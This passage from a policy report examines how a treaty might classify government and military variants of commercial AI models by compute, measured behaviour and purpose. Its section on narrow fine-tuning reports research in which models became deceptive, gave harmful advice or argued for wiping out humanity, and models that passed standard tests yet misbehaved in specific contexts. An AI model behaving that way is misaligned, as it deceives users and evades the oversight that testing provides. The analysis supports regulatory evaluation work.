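
The choice of denominator can make this worse. Suppose each contractor compares the compute it adds with the total used to train the model it received, including everything earlier contractors added. Three rounds, each adding just under a third, would multiply the total compute by almost (4/3)³, or about 2.37. The added compute would then exceed the original by more than a third, although no contractor had crossed the limit.

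An accumulation rule would keep *B* fixed at the base model's compute and let *A* grow with every later run on the way to the variant:

*A* = *A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₙ

The compute total should carry over when one organisation passes the weights to another, or the count would restart at zero with each new contractor. Each organisation would have to pass on its compute figures with the model. Training runs on a sibling variant would not count unless someone merged the two models, in which case the training behind both should count. The Commission already includes the training behind merged weights when it measures cumulative compute.

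The count of added training compute could restart once inspectors have tested the variant. Otherwise, a variant that crossed the limit once would stay above it permanently, and later training would never trigger another test.

Scher and colleagues' draft also sets its limits per run, and neither its definitions nor its training article includes an accumulation rule. Splitting would be less useful there. To carry out 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning in runs below 10²³ FLOP, the contractor would need more than 1,000 runs, and inspectors, who would have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, would presumably notice the pattern. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so an accumulation rule would still matter for developers willing to make many very small changes.

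### Using compute only to trigger a review

Most of these problems are less serious if crossing the limit only starts a review. Inspectors, or cleared national staff, would then examine the variant and decide what had changed. A company that padded its training would get more scrutiny, and a variant just over the limit would not gain or lose an exemption because of a 30% error in the compute estimate.

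Compute suits this role because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. A planned reinforcement-learning programme of 10²⁶ FLOP can trigger a report while there is still time to arrange tests. The review would cover measured abilities as well as compute, so it could still suit the researchers who, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, favour using several measures together.

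A review trigger can also be set much lower than the threshold for counting a variant as a new model. A trigger of 10²² FLOP would cover the fine-tuning on intelligence reports, which a threshold set at any plausible share of the base model's compute would miss. The trigger would also cover much harmless work, because 16 H100 chips can reach that figure in about a week. The treaty could require only a short notice in most of those cases, and a full review above a higher figure or when the developer had loosened the model's safeguards.

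The compute test should not decide whether a variant is military. A company could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to make a model better at general programming and then sell it to a defence ministry. That much training would justify new tests, but it would not make the variant military. A variant with little added training could still be harmful, because a company can switch off a filter without any training.

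## Testing function by measured behaviour

The function test measures the effect of a change rather than the amount of training used to make it. In the behavioural form of the test, evaluators give the base model and the variant the same tasks and classify the variant as new if the results differ by more than a set amount.

The most detailed proposal for such a test comes from a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider when a modified model should count as a distinct one under the EU's AI Act. They think the question has no objective answer but that a change in behaviour is relevant. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

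Storing the weights in another file format or running them on different chips requires no testing if the outputs stay the same. ChatGPT Gov would therefore count as the same model as GPT-4o if OpenAI changed only the hosting. Pacchiardi and colleagues also treat better prompts and added tools as changes around the model rather than to it, even though they can improve its performance.

Under a treaty, evaluators should test the installed system as well as the weights, because testing the weights alone would miss a switched-off filter. They should test the system with a fixed list of the tools it may use.

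### Comparing capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two direct measures of behavioural change. The one they prefer compares capability profiles, which are short lists of scores for broad abilities. A companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, explains how to produce the scores. It starts from 14 abilities and selects four:

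- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

A language model follows written guides to rate how much of each ability a test task demands. The existing collection has more than 16,000 rated tasks. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When evaluators measure one ability at a given level, they leave out tasks that demand a higher level of any other ability, so that weak logic, for example, does not lower a model's score for reading comprehension.

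If *o*₁ to *o*₄ are the original model's scores and *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the variant's, the distance between the profiles is the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = |*o*₁ − *v*₁| + |*o*₂ − *v*₂| + |*o*₃ − *v*₃| + |*o*₄ − *v*₄|

The alternative to summing the four differences is to take only the largest. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes add up. Suppose one round of fine-tuning raises a model's comprehension score by 0.3 and a second raises its reasoning score by 0.4. The sum is 0.7 and the largest difference is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the variant would count as new if the differences were summed, but not if only the largest were used. The steps do not add up if the second round reverses the first, but in that case the variant has moved back towards the base model.

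The study acknowledges that the largest difference is better for checking that no single ability has changed too much. Treaty inspectors would often care about this, since a jump in one dangerous skill matters more than small gains everywhere. A treaty could set a limit for each.

The choice of abilities is a bigger problem for government variants. The companion study leaves ten abilities, including planning, out of its core four. In the earlier compute example, the contractor's training in military planning might therefore hardly change the four scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect only a minor loss of sensitivity from using four abilities, which is reasonable for general-purpose products but less so for a model trained for one job. They also say that capability profiles are unsuitable for detecting improvement in a few specific tasks, and many government variants are built to make such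 improvements.

### Comparing single answers

The other direct measure compares the two models' answers question by question. Two models can have the same reasoning score and still fail on different questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues use Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA to study how similar AI models are. It uses the probability that each model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question.

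Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose that on one question the base model gives option A a probability of 0.9 and option B 0.1, while the variant gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Their agreement on that question is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Evaluators average this figure over all the questions.

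Good models agree often simply because both are usually right. As Goel and colleagues point out, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same quality would reach. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has *k* options:

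chance agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*k* − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented case, each question has four options, both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.85, and their observed agreement is 0.92. Chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.73. CAPA is then (0.92 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73), or about 0.70. A score of 1 means both models always put all their probability on the same option, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

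The score depends partly on how sure the models are, so 0.70 does not mean "70% the same". A model that gave 0.85 to the right option and 0.05 to each of the other three on every question would have an observed agreement of 0.73 and a CAPA score of zero with an exact copy of itself. Evaluators should therefore compare the base model with itself first. A variant that scores 0.70 against the base model has barely changed if the base model scores 0.72 against itself, but the difference is real if the base model scores 0.95.

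CAPA depends heavily on which questions the evaluators choose. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this a weakness for general-purpose models, because a small set of questions would not represent a model's overall behaviour and a large enough set would be impractical. But they note that evaluators can use this dependence to look for changes in one subject. For a variant trained on intelligence reports, a few hundred questions about such reports would probably reveal more than four broad scores.

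### A variant that only refuses less

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model so that it no longer refuses to work on secret documents, one of the changes Anthropic described for Claude Gov. The scores in the table are invented.

| Measure | Base model | Variant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
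| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Refusals on classified material | 60% | 5% | 55 percentage points |

The distance between the capability profiles is 0.2, so on any sensible threshold the variant counts as the same model as its base. The measure does not detect the one change that was the company's reason for making the variant.

CAPA could also miss this change. Ordinary benchmark questions contain nothing classified, so they would give neither model a reason to refuse. Even with questions about secret documents, the recommended calculation would hide most of the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues advise evaluators to use only the probabilities of the option labels, such as A, B and C, rescaled to add up to 1. If the base model put 60% of its probability on beginning a refusal, the rescaling would remove that 60% from the comparison. Evaluators would have to record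 refusals separately or add "declines to answer" as an option.

### Adding tendencies to the profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise the gap. They suggest adding propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, to a model's capability profile, because these tendencies and therefore the model's risks can change while its abilities stay the same. They leave the details to future work.

Three of the four researchers took part in some of that work. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the observation that more ability generally helps a model succeed, while a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Refusal fits this description well, since a model that refuses everything is useless and one that refuses nothing is dangerous. Each task therefore gets a band, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*, within which a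 model's tendency *θ* should fall:

probability of success = *K* × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band, and *K* scales the curve to reach 1 in the middle. At either edge, the model succeeds about half the time. Evaluators estimate *θ* by finding the value that best fits the model's successes and failures over many tasks.

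The researchers tested this method on 12 models and four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering without the necessary knowledge. They instructed each model to show a tendency at seven strengths, and for most combinations of model and tendency, the measured level closely followed the instruction. They also tested whether adding the tendencies to measures of capability helped predict which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks not used to train the predictor, this raised a standard accuracy score, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.019. On benchmarks used in training, there was no significant gain. The method can measure a tendency, but the evidence that this helps predict performance on ordinary tasks is modest.

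In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues published a larger set of tests in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with scoring guides and 8,376 questions for 28 tendencies. These include risk aversion, conformity and the need for power, but not refusal. The questions also need more work. When a second language model rated them, it reproduced the intended range exactly for only 30.5%, although it came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

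A treaty would need its own scale for refusals, and a band of acceptable rates would suit it. A model should almost never refuse a cleared analyst who asks for a summary of a secret report, but it should nearly always refuse a stranger who asks for help building a weapon. A refusal rate of 5% on classified material could be correct for the agency and far too low for the public.

Adding refusals to the distance between profiles would work badly because the result would depend on the scale used. The variant's distance from its base would rise from 0.2 to 0.75 if refusals were scored from 0 to 1, but to 2.95 if they were scored from 0 to 5. A separate limit for each tendency would avoid this problem and show inspectors which behaviour had changed.

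### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Evaluators also need to test for unintended changes. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

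Very small changes to the weights can be enough. Researchers have produced the effect with a single low-rank adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank. For a table of 10,000 × 10,000 weights, this adapter has 20,000 trainable numbers, or 0.02% as many as the table.

Domingues and colleagues measured the effect more carefully. They fine-tuned eight models with openly available weights on each of 13 data sets, using the same training method every time, and compared each result with the model before fine-tuning. The 3,202 test items covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Items from the same subject as the training data did not count. The researchers expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

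shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over the 13 data sets for four of the models. The capability column shows the change in average score on three ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Capability (percentage points) | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception |
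|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Fine-tuning changed capability by no more than 1.7 points on average in six of the eight models, yet five of those six behaved worse afterwards. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case. Its capability barely changed, so a comparison of capabilities alone would have classified it as the same model, but its deception rate rose by more than two-fifths of the gap between its earlier rate and 100%. If it had deceived in 50% of test cases before fine-tuning, it would do so in about 71% afterwards.

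The content of the training data mattered more than the amount. For 12 of the 13 data sets, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these copies hardly shifted. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues used a similar control in the original experiment, and most of the broad effect disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

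These results do not mean that a government variant will become deceptive. Most of the training sets contained deliberately bad answers, which a company would be unlikely to use for a paying customer. The effect may also be fragile, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent correction was largely a side effect of differences in answer length.

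For classification, a fragile effect is still a reason to test. If a detail as minor as answer length can decide whether bad behaviour spreads, neither the company nor an inspector can rule out such spread by reading a description of the training. Government variants also carry a more ordinary risk. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier research in which small amounts of fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that trained a model only to handle secret documents could unintentionally weaken the model's other refusals.

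### Predicting behaviour from the change itself

Full testing is slow and expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are facts about the modification that might predict its effect. These include its financial cost, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as how far the weights moved. All of these apply to fine-tuning and distillation. For quantisation, which just rounds the weights, they consider only strength applicable.

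None of the proxies has an established link to behaviour, so the study proposes a protocol for finding one. For a given method of modification, researchers would:

1. Choose the measurements that describe the change.
2. Design experiments that vary these measurements systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to a set of models.
4. Measure the distance between each model's capability profiles before and after.
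5. If the measurements predict that distance well enough, convert the limit on the distance into a limit on the proxy.

For quantisation, researchers could round the weights of several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and record how much each model's profile changed. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, a regulator could set a limit in bits and skip the full test.

This looks promising for quantisation and much less so for fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues used one training method throughout, but the average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models. They suggest that Qwen3.8-27B barely changed because its unusual design left much of the network out of reach of their adapters. It would also be hard to distinguish a harmful training set from a closely matched harmless one using a proxy based on compute or the amount of data. Because the protocol compares only capability profiles,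 even a successful proxy would not predict changes in refusals or deception. Pacchiardi and colleagues are themselves sceptical that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model.

The study sets no threshold for either direct measure or for the proxies. It describes the choice as mostly a policy decision that would benefit from data on how many modified models each candidate threshold would classify as distinct. How low the threshold can go is partly a technical matter, because a model's results vary a little from one set of questions to the next. When Domingues and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned model on different random samples of their items, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically about 0.07, so a threshold below that would classify a model as different from itself.

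A threshold set above measurement noise would create the same incentives as compute limits. Governments with many variants would want a high threshold if new models carried more duties, and a low one if new models were exempt. Behavioural difference, like added compute, should therefore trigger duties rather than an exemption.

### Joint testing of the base model and the variant

Whoever chooses the tests can strongly influence the result. When Domingues and colleagues trained the eight models on insecure code, the resulting versions averaged zero on the eight questions that most earlier studies had used, but the broader test showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. A company that wanted its variant to count as unchanged could choose the eight questions,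 and a suspicious foreign government could keep adding tests until it found a difference.

Joint testing would limit this freedom. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results to decide who is responsible for a harmful answer. For example, if a modified model used as a car-insurance chatbot discriminates against some customers, the original developer is at fault if the original model does the same. Otherwise, the fault lies with whoever modified it.

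Under a treaty, the developer, the government customer and the inspectors could agree on a core set of tests before anyone saw the results. Each side could add a fixed number of its own, and all the tests would have to run on both models. The developer would need to keep an exact copy of the base model, since developers replace their commercial models every few months. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository for such reference copies, which range from gigabytes to terabytes. A developer that did not want to deposit its model could instead present evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement.

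Evaluators often use one AI model to mark another's answers, so the results depend on the grader as well as the questions. Goel and colleagues found that such graders favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. On a classified network, the most convenient grader might be the variant itself or another model from the same company, so the rules should require a grader unrelated to the variant.

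Secret tasks are harder to test, because the agency cannot show foreign inspectors the documents its variant was made to read. Hacker and Holweg divide testing between the original developer, which tests the base model on standard benchmarks, and the organisation that adapts it, which tests the result in its intended setting. A similar division would help with government variants. Inspectors could run the public tests, while cleared national staff ran the secret ones on both the base model and the variant and reported only the differences. A large gain in one language would still suggest where the agency is focusing, so the reports might have to use broad categories.

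Refusals may be easier to test without classified information. Evaluators could invent an intelligence report, give it realistic classification markings, and ask both models to summarise it. The models would presumably react to the markings and the style, whether or not the contents were real.

The last difficulty is that a base model may have abilities that its safeguards hide. If the model refuses most requests to attack a computer network, it will score badly on a hacking test. A variant that refuses less often will score much better, and evaluators could mistake the improvement for a new skill. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing evaluations for confusing what a model can do with what it will do.

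Joint testing can separate the two if it includes a third version, the base model with its refusals and filters removed as far as possible. Suppose the three versions complete these shares of a set of hacking tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base model as sold | 15% |
| Base model without safeguards | 62% |
| Variant | 65% |

Of the variant's 50-point advantage over the public product, 47 points come from abilities that the base model already had. Only 3 points could come from extra training, and those may be noise. The inspectors should treat the variant as the same model with fewer safeguards, and ask who has access to it. If the variant had completed 90% of the tasks, the training would have added a substantial skill, and the duties that apply to a new model would make sense.

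The version without safeguards would itself be dangerous, so it should stay on the developer's computers. If the developer refused to make one, evaluators could count only the tasks that the base model attempted. Domingues and colleagues do something similar for several behaviours, leaving refusals out of the error rate and reporting them separately. This method is weaker here because the tasks a model attempts are probably not typical of the ones it refuses.

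Tendencies can be hidden in the same way as abilities. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traced broad misalignment to a pattern of internal activity present before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening it in a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Domingues and colleagues also cite research in which attempts to fix misalignment left models that passed the standard tests but misbehaved in a particular context. In a government variant, that context could be a document format that exists only on the agency's network, and only tests run by cleared staff would include it.

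## Testing function by purpose and use

Behavioural tests can show that a variant has gained a skill, but a skill alone does not make the variant military. An air force or a refugee agency could use a model that has become better at reading Persian. Under the second form of the function test, officials classify a variant by what the company made it for, or by how the government uses it.

### Three standards for "military"

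A variant could count as military because its developer designed it for military use, because the developer supplies it only to military users, or because those users employ it in military operations.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a commercial model on intelligence reports and sells the variant only to a defence ministry. The ministry's pay office uses it to check salary claims, analysts use it to summarise intercepted messages, and a targeting team later uses it to rank possible targets for air strikes.

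| Standard | Payroll | Intelligence analysis | Target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for military use | Military | Military | Military |
| Supplied only to military users | Military | Military | Military |
| Used in military operations | Not military | Depends on whether it supports an operation | Military |

The design and supply standards each classify the variant as a whole, so they treat its use for payroll the same as its use for target selection. The two standards can give different results. If the company also sells a copy to the tax authority, the variant fails the supply standard, although its design has not changed. An unmodified commercial model bought by the ministry would fail the design standard even while it was being used to rank targets.

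Only the use standard separates the three jobs, and it has trouble classifying the middle one, intelligence analysis. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) treats intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance as one class of military applications. It cites the contractor Primer Technologies, which advertised a platform for automatically turning public information into targeting reports. A summary of where an enemy commander sleeps is intelligence analysis, but it may also be most of the work of choosing a target.

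The standards also become usable at different times. Officials can judge design from the training plan and supply from the contract, but they can't judge use until the variant is running. A use standard therefore comes too late to decide whether the company should have reported the training.

### Aircraft in military service

The best-known standard based on use is in the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. Article 3 applies the convention only to civil aircraft and treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft, which need permission to fly over another country. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), an aircraft's status depends on its usage, and ownership, registration and markings matter only as evidence of that usage.

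The Boeing 737 shows how little design counts in determining function. The U.S. Navy's P-8A Poseidon is a patrol aircraft with the airframe of the 737-800, plus a weapons bay, torpedoes and cruise missiles. It comes off a commercial assembly line and receives its military modifications after final assembly. Boeing's *P-8 Poseidon* claims 86% commonality between the P-8 and the civil 737 of the same generation.

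A P-8A on a navy patrol is a state aircraft because it is in military service, not because it has a weapons bay. An ordinary 737 can become a state aircraft if an air force charters it to carry troops, although ICAO lists such charters among the doubtful cases. A retired P-8A that carried freight for an airline would be civil. Under the same rule, an unmodified chatbot could be military if an army used it, and a heavily retrained variant could be civilian if it were used for civilian purposes.

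After the First World War, states also tried to classify aircraft by their technical features. The peace treaty barred Germany from having an air force, so the victors needed to tell military aircraft from civil ones. Their expert commission said this was impossible, but the victors insisted, and the commission produced the "Nine Rules" of 1922, which relied on measures such as engine size, speed and useful load. Many civil aircraft soon met the criteria, and the rules fell out of use. A treaty that defined military AI by training compute or test scores would probably fail in the same way, because commercial models may exceed today's military models within a year.

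"Used in military services" is itself vague, deliberately so according to the chairman of the drafting committee. ICAO's staff proposed eleven factors for judging a flight, with no fixed weights. Several have a plausible equivalent for a variant:

| Factor for a flight | Possible equivalent for a variant |
|---|---|
| Cargo: military supplies or ordinary goods | The data that the variant processes |
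| Passengers: officials or the public | The people who receive its answers |
| Crew and operator | The organisation that runs the installation and writes its instructions |
| Secrecy: whether the crew files a normal flight plan | Whether the network is classified |
| Area of operations: whether there is fighting nearby | Whether the answers feed a current operation |
| Ownership and registration | The contract and the product name |

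No single factor determines classification. Carrying munitions does not in itself make an aircraft a state aircraft, and by analogy, summarising one army document would not make a variant military.

Such a list is weak because each side can choose the factors that suit it. In October 1985, US aircraft forced an Egypt Air flight to land in Sicily because it was carrying people the United States linked to the hijacking of the cruise ship Achille Lauro. The pilot considered the flight a civil charter. The United States called the plane a state aircraft, citing the mission's exclusive state purpose, its secrecy and the armed soldiers on board. Four months later, Israeli fighters diverted a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials. Israel argued that it was a state aircraft, while Libya produced the plane's civil registration and certificate of airworthiness. ICAO's governing council condemned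 Israel.

Both arguments took place after the interception. A dispute over a variant would also tend to come late, perhaps after the government had used it in a war.

Some authorities use shortcuts to avoid judging every flight. SKYbrary's *State Aircraft* describes a 2001 rule of Eurocontrol, Europe's air-traffic organisation, under which any aircraft on a military register counts as being in military service. A civil-registered aircraft has to be in military, customs or police service to qualify as a state aircraft. An Australian act classed the country's own military aircraft by who operated them and foreign ones by what they did (Australian Government, 1960). A government knows which aircraft belong to its own forces, but it can often only observe what a foreign aircraft is doing. Foreign governments may not be able to observe what a secret variant of an AI model is doing.

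### "Specially designed" in US arms-export law

American arms-export law classifies items mostly by design rather than use. Under *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an item's intended military or civilian use after export is not, by itself, a factor in deciding whether the arms rules apply. Many entries on the US Munitions List instead cover items that are "specially designed", a term that the eCFR's *Specially designed* defines broadly and then narrows with a set of exceptions.

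A lawyer would take a variant through three steps:

1. Find an entry on the munitions list that fits the variant's characteristics and functions. The Code of Federal Regulations directs readers to the definition only if that entry contains the words "specially designed".
2. Apply the catch. It covers an item whose development gave it the properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance or function. It also covers software for use in or with a defence article.
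3. Apply the releases, which can free software that the catch has covered.

The payroll function would probably never reach the second step, because payroll software does not match an entry for weapons. If a variant instead runs inside a targeting system on the munitions list, the relevant entry uses the term "specially designed", and lawyers accept a model as software, the catch covers the variant as software for use in a defence article, however little the developer changed. The variant is then controlled unless one of the releases excludes it.

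One release covers software that has the same function and performance capabilities as, and equivalent form and fit to, software used with an unlisted product that is or was in production. A hosting-only variant should qualify, because the same weights already run on ordinary commercial servers. A variant that the developer fine-tuned to recognise missile launchers would not qualify if it did that job much better than the commercial model.

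A variant that only refuses less is harder to classify, because the result depends on the wording of its function. A 2019 text of the rule on LegalFix defines the performance capability of software as its effectiveness in performing "a designated function". The variant performs like its base model at summarising documents in general, but if the designated function is summarising secret documents, which the base model often declines to do, the variant is far more effective. This is true even though its training added no skill.

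Two other releases depend on what the developer knew. One covers items developed for use with both listed and unlisted products, and the other covers general-purpose items developed with no particular product in mind. A commercial base model fits the general-purpose release well. A missile-launcher variant could still qualify for the first release if the company had developed the same training for an unlisted product as well, such as a survey drone.

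The developer needs documents from the time of development to prove this, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. Without them, it can't rely on either release. "Knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a developer wilfully avoids the facts. A company therefore could not escape the definition by deliberately not asking the air force what the variant was for.

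European practice makes a similar distinction for standard products. Under guidance from the French Ministry of Armed Forces (2022), an item chosen from an uncontrolled product line is not "specially designed for military use" merely because it passes military tests. By this reasoning, ChatGPT Gov would not become military by meeting government security rules. But the EU's list of defence products, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/43/EC* (2009), covers ground vehicles "specially designed or modified for military use". Applied to AI, the word "modified" would cover a fine-tuned variant of a civilian model.

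Exporters usually want the civilian label, as Boeing did for its airliners, while an AI developer seeking an exemption would want the military one. The documentary rule can work in both cases if the burden of proof stays on whoever wants the lighter treatment. A company with no dated records of a military design could not then claim the exemption.

### Toxic chemicals and permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a test of purpose with a physical check. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, which implements the convention, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Their origin and method of production make no difference, so a state can't avoid the rule by buying from a civilian factory.

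An army may keep a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, because protection is a permitted purpose. If it keeps many tonnes and gives the same explanation, inspectors can see that the quantity is inconsistent with the stated purpose without having to know the army's intentions.

The permitted purposes include military ones that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, so an air force can store a poisonous rocket fuel. The convention does not need a general definition of "military", since an army and a fertiliser company can both have permitted purposes.

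An AI treaty could follow this order by covering every variant unless its declared purpose qualifies for the exemption and the facts fit the declaration. Suppose an intelligence agency declares that a variant translates intercepted messages. A text-only system with a few hundred users would fit that declaration. A link that sends coordinates to drones would contradict it, as would enough chips to produce a thousand times more text than the agency's analysts could read. The number of copies of the weights would be poor evidence of quantity because copies are easy to make, but running a model at scale takes hardware that people can count.

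It is harder to infer purpose from the "type" of a model than from the type of a chemical. A nerve agent has few civilian uses, while the same model weights can translate a letter, write payroll software and rank targets. A check of type would have to cover the installed system, including its tools and connections, and would detect a falsely declared purpose only if the actual purpose required different equipment.

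### A changed purpose under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems with certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, as high-risk and requires a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A change made after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The Act treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment.

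*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to screen job applicants. Its personnel department reconfigures the software to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes would probably make the software a new system.

If the defence ministry had bought an assessed payroll system and moved it to target selection, a treaty with this rule could treat it as a new system even though its weights had not changed. Neither the lineage test nor the compute test would detect the change in use.

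The rule needs an assessed purpose to compare with, and general-purpose systems usually have none. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a copy of the Act's definitions, describes such a system as one that can "serve a variety of purposes". The Act does make anyone who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use responsible as its provider. CERRE considers this clear when a company builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot. It is much less clear when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and some start asking it to compare candidates.

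Military use could drift in the same way. An officer might paste sensor reports into an office assistant and ask for a summary, then a comparison of the sites, and a week later a ranking of which to strike first. Nobody would have decided to deploy a targeting system. An AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks with software tools, might even rank targets as part of a broader assignment that never mentioned them.

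The European Commission has tried to stop providers from avoiding the rules through how they define a system's purpose. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses will be deemed to intend them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A treaty could likewise treat a "defence use only" label as insufficient if the company also markets the variant for tasks such as booking travel.

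But if a ministry buys a variant for a purpose as broad as "all lawful purposes", target selection is already included, so starting to use the variant for that task does not change its intended purpose. CERRE similarly notes that providers of high-risk systems can define the first assessment broadly to reduce the number of later changes that need a new one. A treaty would need a list of specific tasks at delivery, so that an unlisted task counted as a change.

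Even a good list would miss some changes, because one system can affect another. In CERRE's hospital example, an update to a program that scores surgical patients for risk alters the inputs of two other programs, one that advises on anaesthetic doses and one that monitors patients for deterioration after surgery. Those two programs have not changed, but both may now operate outside the range in which they were tested. Similarly, if a separate targeting program uses the output of a variant for intelligence analysis, retraining the variant could change which targets the program recommends. Reviewing only the variant's purpose would not reveal this.

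CERRE wants routine updates to remain outside the rule, and suggests that regulators could periodically check whether several small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or advised on CERRE's publication series, and they have an obvious interest in avoiding repeated assessments. The periodic check is still a sensible idea for variants, because their uses, like their weights, may change gradually.

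### What a stated purpose is worth

Purpose is the easiest of the available tests for developers and governments to manipulate. A company can declare a military purpose in one sentence before it has trained anything, and the customer can then change the use in a day by giving the payroll office's login to a targeting team. Changing a variant's lineage would require pre-training another model, which would take months and a large data centre.

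A test based on purpose and use comes closest to what states mean when they ask for a military exemption. They want to protect war plans, intelligence and weapons, and neither a model's FLOP count nor the model it was derived from shows whether it involves those things. ICAO's staff likewise preferred use as the test for aircraft, after comparing it with ownership, technical features, registration, markings and type of operator.

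A treaty can limit the harm by narrowing the exemption that a declaration provides. The exemption could apply only while the variant's actual use matched its declared purpose, and only to work done for that purpose. A declaration made in 2027 would then not exempt a pre-training run that the company began in 2025 for its commercial customers.

### Government users who are not military

Many buyers of government variants are civilian agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Claude for public health, and ChatGPT Gov is open to agencies generally. If the treaty exempted all "government AI", it would exempt a variant that answers questions about vaccines as well as one that selects targets.

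Aviation law has faced this problem because governments also use aircraft to fight fires, carry the post, study the weather and transport presidents. According to ICAO, the predominant view is that all of these aircraft are civil under the Chicago Convention, because Article 3 lists only military, customs and police services in its description of state aircraft. The Paris Convention of 1919 called some of them state aircraft, but applied the rules for private aircraft to all state aircraft except military, customs and police ones.

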